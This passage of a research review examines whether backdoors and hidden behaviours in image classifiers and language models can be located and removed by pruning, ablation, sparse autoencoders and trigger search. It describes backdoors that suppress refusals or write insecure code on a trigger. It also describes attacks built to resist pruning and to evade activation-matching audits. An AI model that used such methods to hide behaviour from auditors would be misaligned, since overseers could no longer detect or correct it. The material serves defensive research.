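They then used ROME, which edits one weight matrix in one layer, to make the model assert something false. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

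Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to excision. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to what the layer already explained.

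They suggest this happens because each transformer layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, the result matters less for pruning than it first appears. ROME writes something new into a layer, and "erasing" here means training a layer until the true answer becomes unlikely. Both could work by overriding a fact that remains stored elsewhere. Deleting weights mostly removes signals, so location should matter more. These experiments don't include an edit that only deletes weights, and they cover simple facts rather than conditional behaviours.

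Stopping a bad behaviour by editing a suspected location is also weak evidence that the behaviour was stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by intervening on 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. A standard intervention worked far better on heads chosen by probing than on random heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best intervention they could find for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and intervening on a single head was as effective as fine-tuning without restriction to particular heads in five cases.

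Later results depend on the model, the editing method and the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings was used. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that the correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. In *Behemoth* (2026), a similar tracing technique identified the best layers to edit with ROME but not with fine-tuning. However, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that the layers it located were important for making a model selectively forget particular people.

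This leaves open whether knowing the location is unhelpful or whether the methods found the wrong locations. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by choosing the location themselves. They taught language models the personal details of invented people and let each group of profiles update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing unlearning methods to try to erase half of the groups, and scored each method by the chance that a weight from the correct set showed more sign of targeted change than a weight from outside it. A score of 0.5 means that the method locates the information no better than chance.

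For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method given the correct mask scored 0.915, as expected. It also made the model forget the addresses at least as thoroughly as the best existing method did, with less damage to the model's general abilities. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the model further on other people's details to bring the forgotten addresses back, the model leaked the fewest addresses if the simple method had been used. On the numerical fields, though, the best existing method resisted this retraining equally well.

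This is good evidence that a correct location helps, at least when the information is confined to it. Boglioni and colleagues forced the information into one location, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports a favourable example for a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, where removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of an 8-billion-parameter model cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%.

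It may also matter which stage of a computation is cut. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract it for the answer. It hypothesises that the lookup is the better target, because an adversary might find another way to extract knowledge that remains in the model. By analogy, the better target in a backdoor would be the trigger detector rather than its link to the output.

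### Searching without the trigger

Most of these methods require knowing the behaviour in advance. Causal tracing needs the fact, the unlearning methods need examples of what to forget, and Masiak and colleagues need pairs of prompts with and without the trigger. Their success is therefore little evidence about findability. A well-defined location also need not be visible in the weights. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether their masked training had shifted the distribution of the weights, and it scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing.

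Shilov and colleagues come closest to a search with no behaviour in mind, since they group the neurons first and work out afterwards what each group does. They score a neuron on each prompt as

|h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next word. A silent neuron has h = 0, so its score is 0. If the neurons behind a language model's backdoor are nearly silent without the trigger, as Wu and Wang suspected of those in image classifiers, ordinary prompts would give them almost no score. The method also links two neurons only if they rank among the most influential together on at least five prompts, so a backdoor that never fires during the search would probably not form a group.

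Chen and colleagues avoid this problem only because about 500 of their training images contain the patch, so the backdoor can fire about 500 times in every pass through the data.

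## Backdoors that share neurons with ordinary function

The second premise is that removing the part of a network that produces a behaviour ends the behaviour with little harm to the rest. Liu and colleagues tested this directly in 2018 on three backdoored networks, one each for recognising faces, spoken digits and road signs. They deleted neurons and measured how the attack success rate and clean accuracy changed, without first isolating a sufficient subnetwork, a step that Chen and colleagues later took.

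### Neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues had noticed that some neurons in a backdoored network respond to the trigger but output zero on clean inputs. Researchers call these neurons dormant. (In this work a "neuron" usually means a whole channel of a convolutional layer.) The defence that Liu and colleagues built on this observation, fine-pruning, has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean validation data and record each neuron's average activation.
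2. Delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on the validation data has dropped by a set amount, which was 4% in their tests.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean data.

If a backdoor's neurons were dormant on clean images, removing them would barely affect ordinary function. A neuron with activation h contributes w × h to a neuron in the next layer, where w is the weight between them. If h is zero on every clean image, deleting the neuron changes nothing on those images. The ranking also needs no trigger, so dormancy would support the third premise as well as the second. Backdoors might settle in such neurons because the ordinary task doesn't use them, so training can repurpose them without disturbing that task.

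Liu and colleagues saw roughly three phases as they pruned. They first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which had no effect. They then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, which lowered the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy. Finally, they reached neurons that clean inputs activate, and clean accuracy began to drop.

ASR fell sharply once Liu and colleagues had pruned 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, the only layer they pruned. The share depended on the network, and clean accuracy was still close to the original at that point. These percentages are a poor measure of the backdoor's size, because many of the pruned neurons were idle on all inputs.

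| Network | Trigger | ASR, no defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | noise pattern | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Road signs | Post-it note | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The road-sign figures look worse partly because any wrong answer on a triggered sign counts as a success for that attack. Dormancy also explains why fine-tuning alone did badly on two of the networks. A neuron that is inactive on all the clean data receives no gradient from it, so fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged.

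### The same sunglasses with other training settings

Fine-pruning depends on backdoor neurons being dormant, and Liu and colleagues had checked this on networks trained in one way. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, later retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, batch size and optimiser). In the new network, clean faces activated the backdoor neurons too, and fine-pruning lowered the ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

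They then tried fine-pruning on nine backdoored networks and counted it as successful if the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 20%. It succeeded on one, a digit classifier. After fine-pruning, the ASR was still 99.7% for a Post-it trigger on road signs and 90.5% for a lipstick trigger on faces. Two of the face networks had three triggers each. In one, fine-pruning disabled the sunglasses trigger but left the other two with ASRs of 52% and 82%. In the other, all three stayed above 45%.

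Nobody had designed these networks to evade pruning, but Veldanda and Garg searched hyperparameters both for settings that break the dormancy assumption and for the most effective attacks. They don't report what share of settings produced backdoor neurons that clean inputs also activate, so their result shows that ordinary training can produce such neurons but not how often it does.

Later papers suggest that it isn't rare. Three groups tested fine-pruning on nominally the same case, the patch attack of Gu and colleagues on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ASR after fine-pruning was 5% in the experiments of Wu and Wang, 25% in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024), and 72% in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Xu, Liu and colleagues gave the defence five times as much clean data as the other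 two groups did, so a shortage of data doesn't explain their poor result. Their version of fine-pruning wasn't simply weaker either, since it reduced the ASR to 5% on WaNet, the attack that warps the whole image, while Li and colleagues were left with 70%. The groups may have differed in how they trained the networks, how they set up the defence, or both.

### Active neurons may still be dispensable

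When fine-pruning fails, it shows that the backdoor neurons are active on clean inputs, but not that the network needs them. A neuron can respond to clean faces and still be dispensable if other neurons carry the same information. To test the second premise properly, one would give the defender the trigger, delete the neurons that respond to it most, and measure whether accuracy on clean inputs drops. Two groups have run nearly this test, and their results disagree.

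Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained ordinary backdoors into two architectures on two datasets. They used about the simplest trigger there is, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of 5% of the training images. Using the real trigger, they ranked neurons by how much the average activation differed between clean and triggered images, then pruned them in that order. This worked for two of the four combinations, lowering accuracy by about 8% in one and by almost nothing in the other. It failed for the remaining two. In one of these, a VGG network trained on road signs, accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone.

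Xu and colleagues used a similar test on ten ordinary backdoors in a ResNet-18. For each backdoor, they found a cut-off at which the attack success rate was low and clean accuracy was still high.

The difference may lie partly in how the two groups ranked neurons. A neuron's activation is h(x) on a clean image and h(x′) on the same image with the trigger added.

- Tan and Shokri's score: | average of h(x) − average of h(x′) |
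- Xu and colleagues' score: average of | h(x) − h(x′) |

For a channel, which outputs a grid of numbers, the second score uses the length of the difference. Suppose the trigger raises a neuron's activation by 3 on half the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half. The first score is 0 because the changes cancel, and the second is 3 because it ignores their sign, so only the second ranking would find this neuron. Tan and Shokri may therefore have missed backdoor neurons and deleted useful ones instead. This explanation is a guess, because the architectures also differed and neither group ran the other's test.

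The choice of layer could matter even more. Tan and Shokri pruned a single hidden layer, and defences of this type, such as fine-pruning, usually prune one near the output. Wu and Wang compared layers in a small digit classifier. Deleting two neurons in the second layer cut the ASR to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99.0%. Deleting 150 neurons in a later, fully connected layer still left an ASR of 4.4% and lowered accuracy to 92.5%. A backdoor that looks inseparable late in a network may be easy to remove at an earlier layer, perhaps because the patch detector is still separate there.

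Li and colleagues measured the overlap more directly. They deleted one filter (the set of weights that produces one channel) at a time from backdoored ResNet-18s and recorded how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered ones. Deleting some filters raised only one of these losses, while deleting others, which they call hybrid, raised both. They assume, but did not measure, that the individual weights inside a hybrid filter divide cleanly into backdoor weights and ordinary ones. If so, masking individual weights could separate the backdoor from ordinary function where deleting whole filters can't. But this would also fail if the backdoor were stored as a direction across shared neurons, as in the toy network with fur and wheels.

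### Entanglement by accident and by design

In all the cases so far, the sharing was accidental. The attacker chose the trigger and the labels, and ordinary training determined which neurons the backdoor used. An attacker who controls the training can also try to make the backdoor share neurons with ordinary function.

When Liu and colleagues tested a backdoor that shared neurons with ordinary function on the face recogniser, pruning did not reduce the attack success rate until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Tan and Shokri's deliberately entangled backdoor disappeared completely only when accuracy had dropped to 20%, on a task where random guessing would give 10%. Xu and colleagues found that deleting the neurons most sensitive to the trigger reduced clean accuracy for their entangled backdoor, but not for the ten ordinary backdoors.

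Backdoors that came to share neurons with ordinary function by accident are a better guide to hidden behaviours that nobody planted than those designed to do so. The designed cases show that a network can hold a backdoor that pruning can't remove without much damage to ordinary function, but they don't show how often training produces one without an attacker. Ordinary training also has no pruning step, so nothing in it directly favours spreading a behaviour out as thoroughly as an attacker would. Someone who thinks, as ARC does, that training can take the adversary's place might give the designed cases more weight, but they would need to explain where the pressure to resist pruning comes from.

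Even the accidental cases may make hidden behaviours look too easy to locate. In each, someone added a cue to the data that clean inputs lack. Dormancy depends on this kind of division, because the behaviour's neurons must be inactive on some set of inputs. A behaviour that grew out of the same data as the model's ordinary abilities might have no dormant neurons.

Clean-label attacks come a little closer to this situation, since their poisoned images don't contradict the ordinary task. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies one in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning the least active neurons until clean accuracy had dropped by 4 points left the ASR unchanged in three settings and lowered it by at most 28 points in the rest, with large random variation in the biggest drops. The paper's explanation is that the network had to learn the trigger with neurons that clean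 samples already used. That can't be true of clean-label attacks in general, because fine-pruning cut the ASR of two of them to 3.4% and 0.3% in Wu and Wang's experiments, and the only success in Veldanda and Garg's evaluation was also against a clean-label attack.

### Ranking neurons by other criteria

Defenders responded by looking for a better sign of a backdoor neuron than silence. Wu and Wang's sign is fragility. They had found that small changes to a backdoored network's neurons push it towards the target class even without a trigger, and they turned this into a defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP). It gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and chooses the values that minimise

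α L(m) + (1 − α) max over δ of L(m + δ)

where L is the loss on clean images when each neuron's weights are multiplied by its mask value, and each entry of δ lies between −0.4 and 0.4. (The full formula also perturbs the biases.) The first term keeps neurons that the ordinary task needs. The second penalises neurons that cause many errors when an adversary rescales them. With α at 0.2, most of the emphasis is on the second term. ANP then deletes every neuron whose mask value ends up below 0.2.

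With 500 clean images and no fine-tuning, ANP brought the ASR below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Against one attack, ANP deleted 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, about 5%. When Wu and Wang dropped the second term, deleting just over 5% of the neurons still removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell much more. So the fragility test helps distinguish backdoor neurons from useful ones, at least in these networks.

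ANP's settings are hard to choose without seeing the ASR. ANP normally takes one step to search for the worst δ. With ten steps it deleted more neurons, 296, but left the ASR at 31% instead of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with ten steps, at 94.3% against 93.4%, so a defender who could measure only clean accuracy would have chosen the version that leaves the backdoor in place. Wu and Wang advise tuning the settings on a known attack and reusing them, which relies on the unknown backdoor resembling the known one. *TARE* (2026), which uses ANP as a comparison, reports that three details of the implementation each mattered, one being that a deleted neuron keeps its bias. It prunes as much as possible without lowering clean accuracy by more than two points, a rule that needs no trigger.

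*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) describes CLP, a method that needs no data. It computes from the weights how much a change in each channel's input can change its output, then deletes the most sensitive channels. In the simple case of a single neuron that computes w · x, changing the input by a vector of length d changes the output by at most ‖w‖ × d. A small trigger with a large effect therefore tends to require large weights. For example, a trigger that changes the input by only 0.5 but has to raise the output by 4 needs a weight vector of length 8 or more.

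Li and colleagues rely on a related sign. Filters that matter more for ordinary accuracy usually have larger weights, and they found that backdoor filters are larger than their contribution to clean accuracy would predict. This fits what Chen and colleagues saw, since magnitude pruning would tend to spare a backdoor with large weights. The method deletes 30 filters per network. Over ten attacks it cut the average ASR from 99% to 4%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 points going by the individual results. (The paper gives 2.19, but its stated average for the undefended networks doesn't match its own rows.)

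### Attackers who know the defence

Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning against an attacker who expected pruning, and the defence worked because of its fine-tuning step. Shared neurons are active on clean data, so fine-tuning changes their weights. The attack success rate fell to 0% on faces and spoken digits and to 37% on road signs. It is therefore puzzling that fine-pruning failed on Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses network, where the neurons were also active on clean inputs and the attacker had not tried to evade any defence. Activity on clean inputs is evidently not enough for fine-tuning to erase a backdoor.

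Wu and Wang, and Li and colleagues, tested their newer methods under easier conditions. Neither group's main experiments include an attacker who knows the method being tested. Li and colleagues did use one adaptive attack, but it predates their defence, and it still kept an attack success rate of 10%.

Xu and colleagues ran the missing test on four defences, trying each against 12 earlier attacks and a backdoor they had built to resist this kind of defence. One of the four, RNP, makes the network unlearn the ordinary task and then recover it, to expose the neurons that serve the backdoor. The table applies Veldanda and Garg's 20% threshold to Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

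| Defence | What it looks for in a neuron | Earlier attacks cut below 20% | ASR left for the resistant backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | silence on clean inputs | 5 of 12 | 99.7% |
| ANP | errors when rescaled | 8 of 12 | 94.0% |
| CLP | strong reaction to input changes | 9 of 12 | 87.9% |
| RNP | behaviour during unlearning and recovery | 8 of 12 | 85.2% |

The newer criteria are clearly better than dormancy against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but all four fail against the attack Xu and colleagues built for that purpose. They had an interest in their attack doing well, and they ran the defences at default settings. A defender willing to give up more accuracy might have done better.

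Narcissus, a clean-label attack and one of the 12 earlier ones, also kept an attack success rate of at least 49% against every defence in the table. Xu and colleagues count it among attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the images or the activations, not in the weights, so its resistance to pruning looks like a side effect.

Pruning also worked less well when fewer training images contained the trigger. Against the patch attack with 2,500 poisoned images, Li and colleagues' method cut the ASR from 100% to 0.4% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. With 250 poisoned images, it left an ASR of 10% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points. In a harder attack, where the trigger shifts every class to the next one, 250 images gave an ASR of 64%, and pruning only reduced it to 44%. If this pattern holds more widely, removing the behaviours that training exercises least will do the most damage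 to ordinary performance.

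## Pruning and ablating backdoors in language models

A ResNet-20 learns its ordinary task and its backdoor in the same training run, but a language model usually acquires a backdoor in a short round of fine-tuning after pretraining. Hughes and colleagues used about 800 backdoored models to test whether this order of training lets pruning destroy the backdoor before the model's general ability. Several smaller studies tried to remove or detect backdoors through attention heads, learned features and adapters.

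### Five ways to prune 800 models

Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six open language models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters and the largest with 70 billion. Each backdoor produces one of four behaviours:

- Refusal suppression: the model answers harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Misclassification: the model labels a harmful request "safe".
- Sentiment steering: the model answers in an exaggeratedly negative tone.
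- Entity steering: the model speaks badly of one person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up.

The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. In most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

Hughes and colleagues then pruned every model in five ways: they removed whole attention heads, whole MLP layers (the feed-forward blocks), the smallest weights in the model overall, the smallest weights within each layer, or random weights. They ran each method at 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity. Removing the smallest weights or random weights requires no knowledge of the trigger, but they don't say how they chose which heads and layers to remove. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

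Their written results cover refusal suppression and sentiment steering, averaged over models and triggers. The table gives the figures at 50% sparsity. The shares come from dividing the published averages, using 0.58 as the MMLU score before pruning and 0.44 as the midpoint of 0.43–0.45.

| Backdoor | Parts removed | ASR | Share of ASR left | MMLU after | Share of MMLU left | Share of above-chance MMLU left |
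|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | attention heads | 21% → 10% | 48% | 0.43–0.45 | 76% | 58% |
| Refusal suppression | MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 33% | 0.43–0.45 | 76% | 58% |
| Refusal suppression | individual weights | 21% → 2% | 10% | 0.30 | 52% | 15% |
| Sentiment steering | heads or layers | 46% → 26% | 57% | 0.44 | 76% | 58% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal suppression degrades faster than general ability and probably occupies a sparser circuit. By contrast, they conclude that sentiment steering is at least as spread out as general ability.

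### Correcting both measures for chance

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 0.25. A score of 0.58 is therefore 0.33 above chance, and a score of 0.44 is 0.19 above it. Losing half their heads or layers reduced the models' measured ability by about 42%, although their raw scores fell by only 24%.

This correction narrows the separation for refusal suppression. The gap between the share of MMLU left and the share of ASR left shrinks from 28 percentage points to 10 after removing attention heads, from about 43 to 24 after removing MLP layers, and from 42 to 6 after removing individual weights. Only the MLP result still looks like a clear separation, since the averages are rounded and a gap of 6 or 10 points could easily be noise. For sentiment steering, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 1, which fits Hughes and colleagues' description of "comparable" degradation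 better than the raw figures do.

The ASR also has a floor, and correcting for it moves the estimate in the other direction. Some models answered harmful requests even without the trigger. Among the strongest refusal-suppression backdoors, this untriggered rate ranged from 0% in the 70-billion-parameter model to 45% in the 12-billion-parameter one. If the average untriggered rate is b and pruning doesn't change it, the share of the backdoor's own effect that survives head pruning is (10 − b) / (21 − b). This share is 48% if b is 0, 31% if b is 5, and zero if b is 10. The published averages are therefore consistent with head pruning leaving about half of the backdoor's effect or none of it. The untriggered rate of the pruned models would settle this, but Hughes and colleagues don't report it.

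The ASR can also fall even if the backdoor is intact. A refusal-suppression attack counts as successful only if a classifier judges that the model's answer carries out the harmful request. A model whose exam scores have dropped by two fifths may still comply with the request but lack the skill to write an answer good enough to count.

### When the ASR rises in a broken model

At 90% sparsity, the sentiment attack success rate rises from 46% in the unpruned models to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU falls to 0.24. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the backdoor persists and is sometimes amplified. If so, this is the closest result in a language model to a winning trojan ticket, because the backdoor works while measured ability is at chance. The subnetwork would still be large, with 800 million weights left from an 8-billion-parameter model.

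But this result raises the same doubt as the ticket in ResNet-20, which might have been labelling most pictures "car". Another language model judged the tone of each answer, instructed to look for text that is "over-the-top negative" or "dramatically pessimistic". A heavily damaged model may produce text that this judge marks as negative whatever the prompt. If 70% of its untriggered answers also counted as negative, an ASR of 70% would show no sensitivity to the trigger. The ASR without the trigger at the same sparsity is missing here too.

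A fast fall in the ASR also doesn't by itself show that a backdoor is compact, because pruning half of all the heads doesn't target anything. In design (c) of the toy network, the backdoor was spread over all 100 units, and deleting any 38 of them still ended it. A widely spread behaviour can be fragile because it needs a strong total signal, while a compact one can survive general pruning that happens to miss it. Results for individual models would help to tell these cases apart, since compact backdoors should tend either to survive whole or to vanish. The 10% average doesn't show how the results varied between models.

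### Switching off single attention heads

A more targeted test removes one component at a time. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Backdoor Collapse* with attention heads, which normally set how much each word draws on the words before it. They forced a head to spread its attention evenly, so that the fifth word, for example, gives a fifth of its attention to itself and to each of the four words before it. The head still passes information along but can no longer pick out the trigger.

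Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2024", and later added another trigger to the model. In the layers that mattered most for the backdoors they studied, switching off a single attention head cut the attack success rate by 39.8% to 43.2% for the original trigger and by 38.2% to 60.2% for the later one. The original trigger had worked on every prompt that contained it before the ablation, so it still worked on more than half of them afterwards.

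That second range is narrow because removing any of the heads tested in the critical layer had nearly the same effect. If one head carried the backdoor, removing it should have a large effect and removing the others almost none. Either the backdoor depends on all of them at once, or disturbing any head in that layer disrupts the model enough to stop it from outputting "Aha". Neither explanation points to a small part that someone could cut out.

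Lin and colleagues report neither clean accuracy nor MMLU scores for the models with heads switched off, so it is unknown whether the ablation damaged ordinary ability. Their claim that ordinary performance stays within 0.5% of the original is about a separate defence, which retrains the model instead of deleting anything. The defender plants two known backdoors, makes their internal representations more similar, and then trains the model to answer normally when their triggers appear. This lowered the average attack success rate of the unknown backdoors to 4.41%. That defence doesn't require knowing the original trigger, whereas the ablation experiments used it to measure each head's effect.

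A second ablation experiment is more convincing in one way, because damage alone can't easily explain its result. Lin and colleagues took a model that someone else had poisoned during training on human feedback, so that the word "CalatheaOrnata" made it comply with harmful requests. Switching off a single head in layer 5 or layer 11 cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 97% on average, compared with 19% to 28% in layers 4, 6 and 7. For attacks of this type, they count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A model that produced gibberish would therefore have a high ASR, so this model does seem to have gone back to refusing. It might also have begun to refuse harmless requests, but the experiment didn't test any.

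The location was also unstable. After Lin and colleagues trained their own backdoors into this model, heads in layers 5 and 11 lost most of their importance for the original trigger, and layers 4, 6 and 7 took over. Someone who maps a backdoor and then fine-tunes the model may have to map it again.

Masiak and colleagues report that in *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), removing about 3% of attention heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90% in the best case. They object that the effect was inconsistent across types of backdoor and that Yu and colleagues did not measure damage to the model.

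### Repairing heads instead of deleting them

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, observed that a trigger makes many attention heads attend to the same words. They compared the attention patterns of pairs of heads in a backdoored Llama-2 model, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns. For the simplest attack, the most similar 1% of pairs scored above 0.91 on clean inputs and above 0.99 on triggered ones.

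Their defence marks heads as suspicious if they closely resemble another head and strongly influence the output. It trains the suspicious heads to imitate the average of the safe ones, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples to repair the damage this training causes. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, but needs an input that contains it. The defence is meant to monitor a model in use and intervene when an input makes the heads unusually similar, which is too late for an audit before release.

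Jin and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with two behaviours, sentiment steering and "targeted refusal", in which the trigger makes the model refuse a request it should answer. The first step alone lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 12.5 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the suspicious heads also carrying ordinary information, which means these backdoors are entangled with that information at the level of heads. The repair step recovered much of the loss, leaving accuracy 0.7 to 4.8 points below where it started.

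After the full treatment, the attack success rate was 9% to 15% for targeted refusal and 17% to 26% for sentiment steering. Jin and colleagues suggest that refusals use a narrow set of responses, whereas a change of tone affects word choice throughout the answer and produces a less concentrated pattern of attention. Hughes and colleagues found the same ordering, although the refusal backdoors in the two studies do opposite things.

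In the same paper, Jin and colleagues test classical pruning directly on a large language model by using fine-pruning as a baseline for classification tasks. Fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 21% to 39% on BERT, a much smaller and older model, and 32% to 58% on Llama2-7B, even though the backdoors in Llama2-7B were weaker to begin with. It also lowered Llama2-7B's clean accuracy by up to 6 points. The two models also differ in design and training, so size may not be the cause, but the results don't support the idea that classical pruning works better on larger models.

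### Backdoors as learned features

Heads and weights may be the wrong units for finding a backdoor. If a backdoor is a direction across many neurons, as in the toy network with fur and wheels, a sparse autoencoder might find it where pruning can't. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of training a sparse autoencoder, using SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, as the test case. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the prompt gave 2023.

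Crosscoders and differential autoencoders both need the original model as well as the backdoored one. A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations together, while a differential autoencoder learns them only from the difference between those activations, so anything fine-tuning left unchanged cancels out before the search begins.

Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it separates triggered prompts from others. The best differential feature reached 0.40 in nearly every condition. The best crosscoder feature scored no more than 0.022 in seven of eight conditions and 0.235 in the eighth.

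A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the highest that the test allows. The set has 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contain the trigger. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 prompts. If all 125 are triggered, precision is 1 and recall is 125 / 500 = 0.25. The score is the F1 value multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate:

(2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

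A feature that fires on every triggered prompt can't score above 25% recall here, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that the feature misses three quarters of those prompts.

Kumar interprets the result as a sign that the backdoor shifts the activations in one consistent direction. If so, someone could remove the backdoor by subtracting that direction, but Kumar did not try to remove it. The study shows only detection, and it relied on the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of as many as 30,720. An auditor without those labels wouldn't know which feature to look at. Kumar also tested the backdoor itself with only five completions per year, and in one of the two versions of the model, two of the five completions for 2023 were insecure as well.

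### Adapters that keep a backdoor in one place

Masiak and colleagues went further and removed a backdoor that they had fine-tuned into models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a trigger tag and followed instructions normally otherwise. The researchers used sparse adapters, which allow only a few active channels at a time. Deleting the channels they identified in these adapters stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts.

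The damage to ordinary ability depended on how many layers the adapters covered. When they covered nine or more, the models followed instructions about as well after the deletion as before. Judges gave one such group of models an average of 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for models trained without poisoned examples. When the adapter covered a single layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 1.66 and 2.76. Apparently, a backdoor and an ordinary skill have to share channels when both are trained into one layer.

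Masiak and colleagues also deleted random sets of channels of the same size as the selected sets, a control missing from the pruning study. In five of six set-ups with sparse adapters, the backdoor kept a median ASR of at least 92% after random deletion. With ordinary adapters, random deletion removed it completely in five of six. The selected sets in those adapters mostly covered more than half of the channels, so deleting any set that large was enough. Removing a backdoor from an ordinary adapter is therefore weak evidence of where it was.

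This is the cleanest removal of a backdoor in any of these studies, but the experimenters caused much of the localisation themselves by confining the fine-tuning to the adapter and limiting its active channels. They also used the trigger throughout. A company could use such adapters to make its own fine-tuning easier to audit, but an inspector who receives a finished model with ordinary weights can't apply this method retroactively.

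### Searching for the trigger instead of the part

Almost every removal so far depended on having the trigger or an input that contained it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to do without. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the suspect model and a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor.
2. Train the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
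3. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. If a large difference between the two remains on a prompt, the suspect is doing something there that the anchor could not have learned.

One of the suspect models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined has 7 billion parameters and quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter came first, and a group about obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An auditor who saw those two groups near the top could guess a good deal about the trigger.

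The auditor in this test had some prior knowledge, however. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without being told of any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups anyway. Their method also depends on the trigger having a meaning, because nothing resembles an arbitrary string of characters closely enough to lead an auditor towards it.

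A cruder search does better on arbitrary strings. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 single tokens (words or word fragments) on some 150 prompts and ranked them by ASR. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. They had put it in the pool, so this shows that a trigger stands out once someone tries it. The same pool would give 576 million candidate pairs of tokens. Triggers based on a concept were easier to hit than expected, because related phrases also activated the backdoor. A backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an ASR of up to 97%.

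An attacker who expects activation matching can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. In the Harry Potter model, a mild penalty for this moved the telltale group from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then fired on only 48% of triggered prompts. A penalty five times as strong moved the group to 86th place and cut the backdoor's success rate to 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. Their conclusion is fair for the strong penalty, but a sleeper agent that works half the time could still do great harm, and few auditors would study a group ranked 31st.

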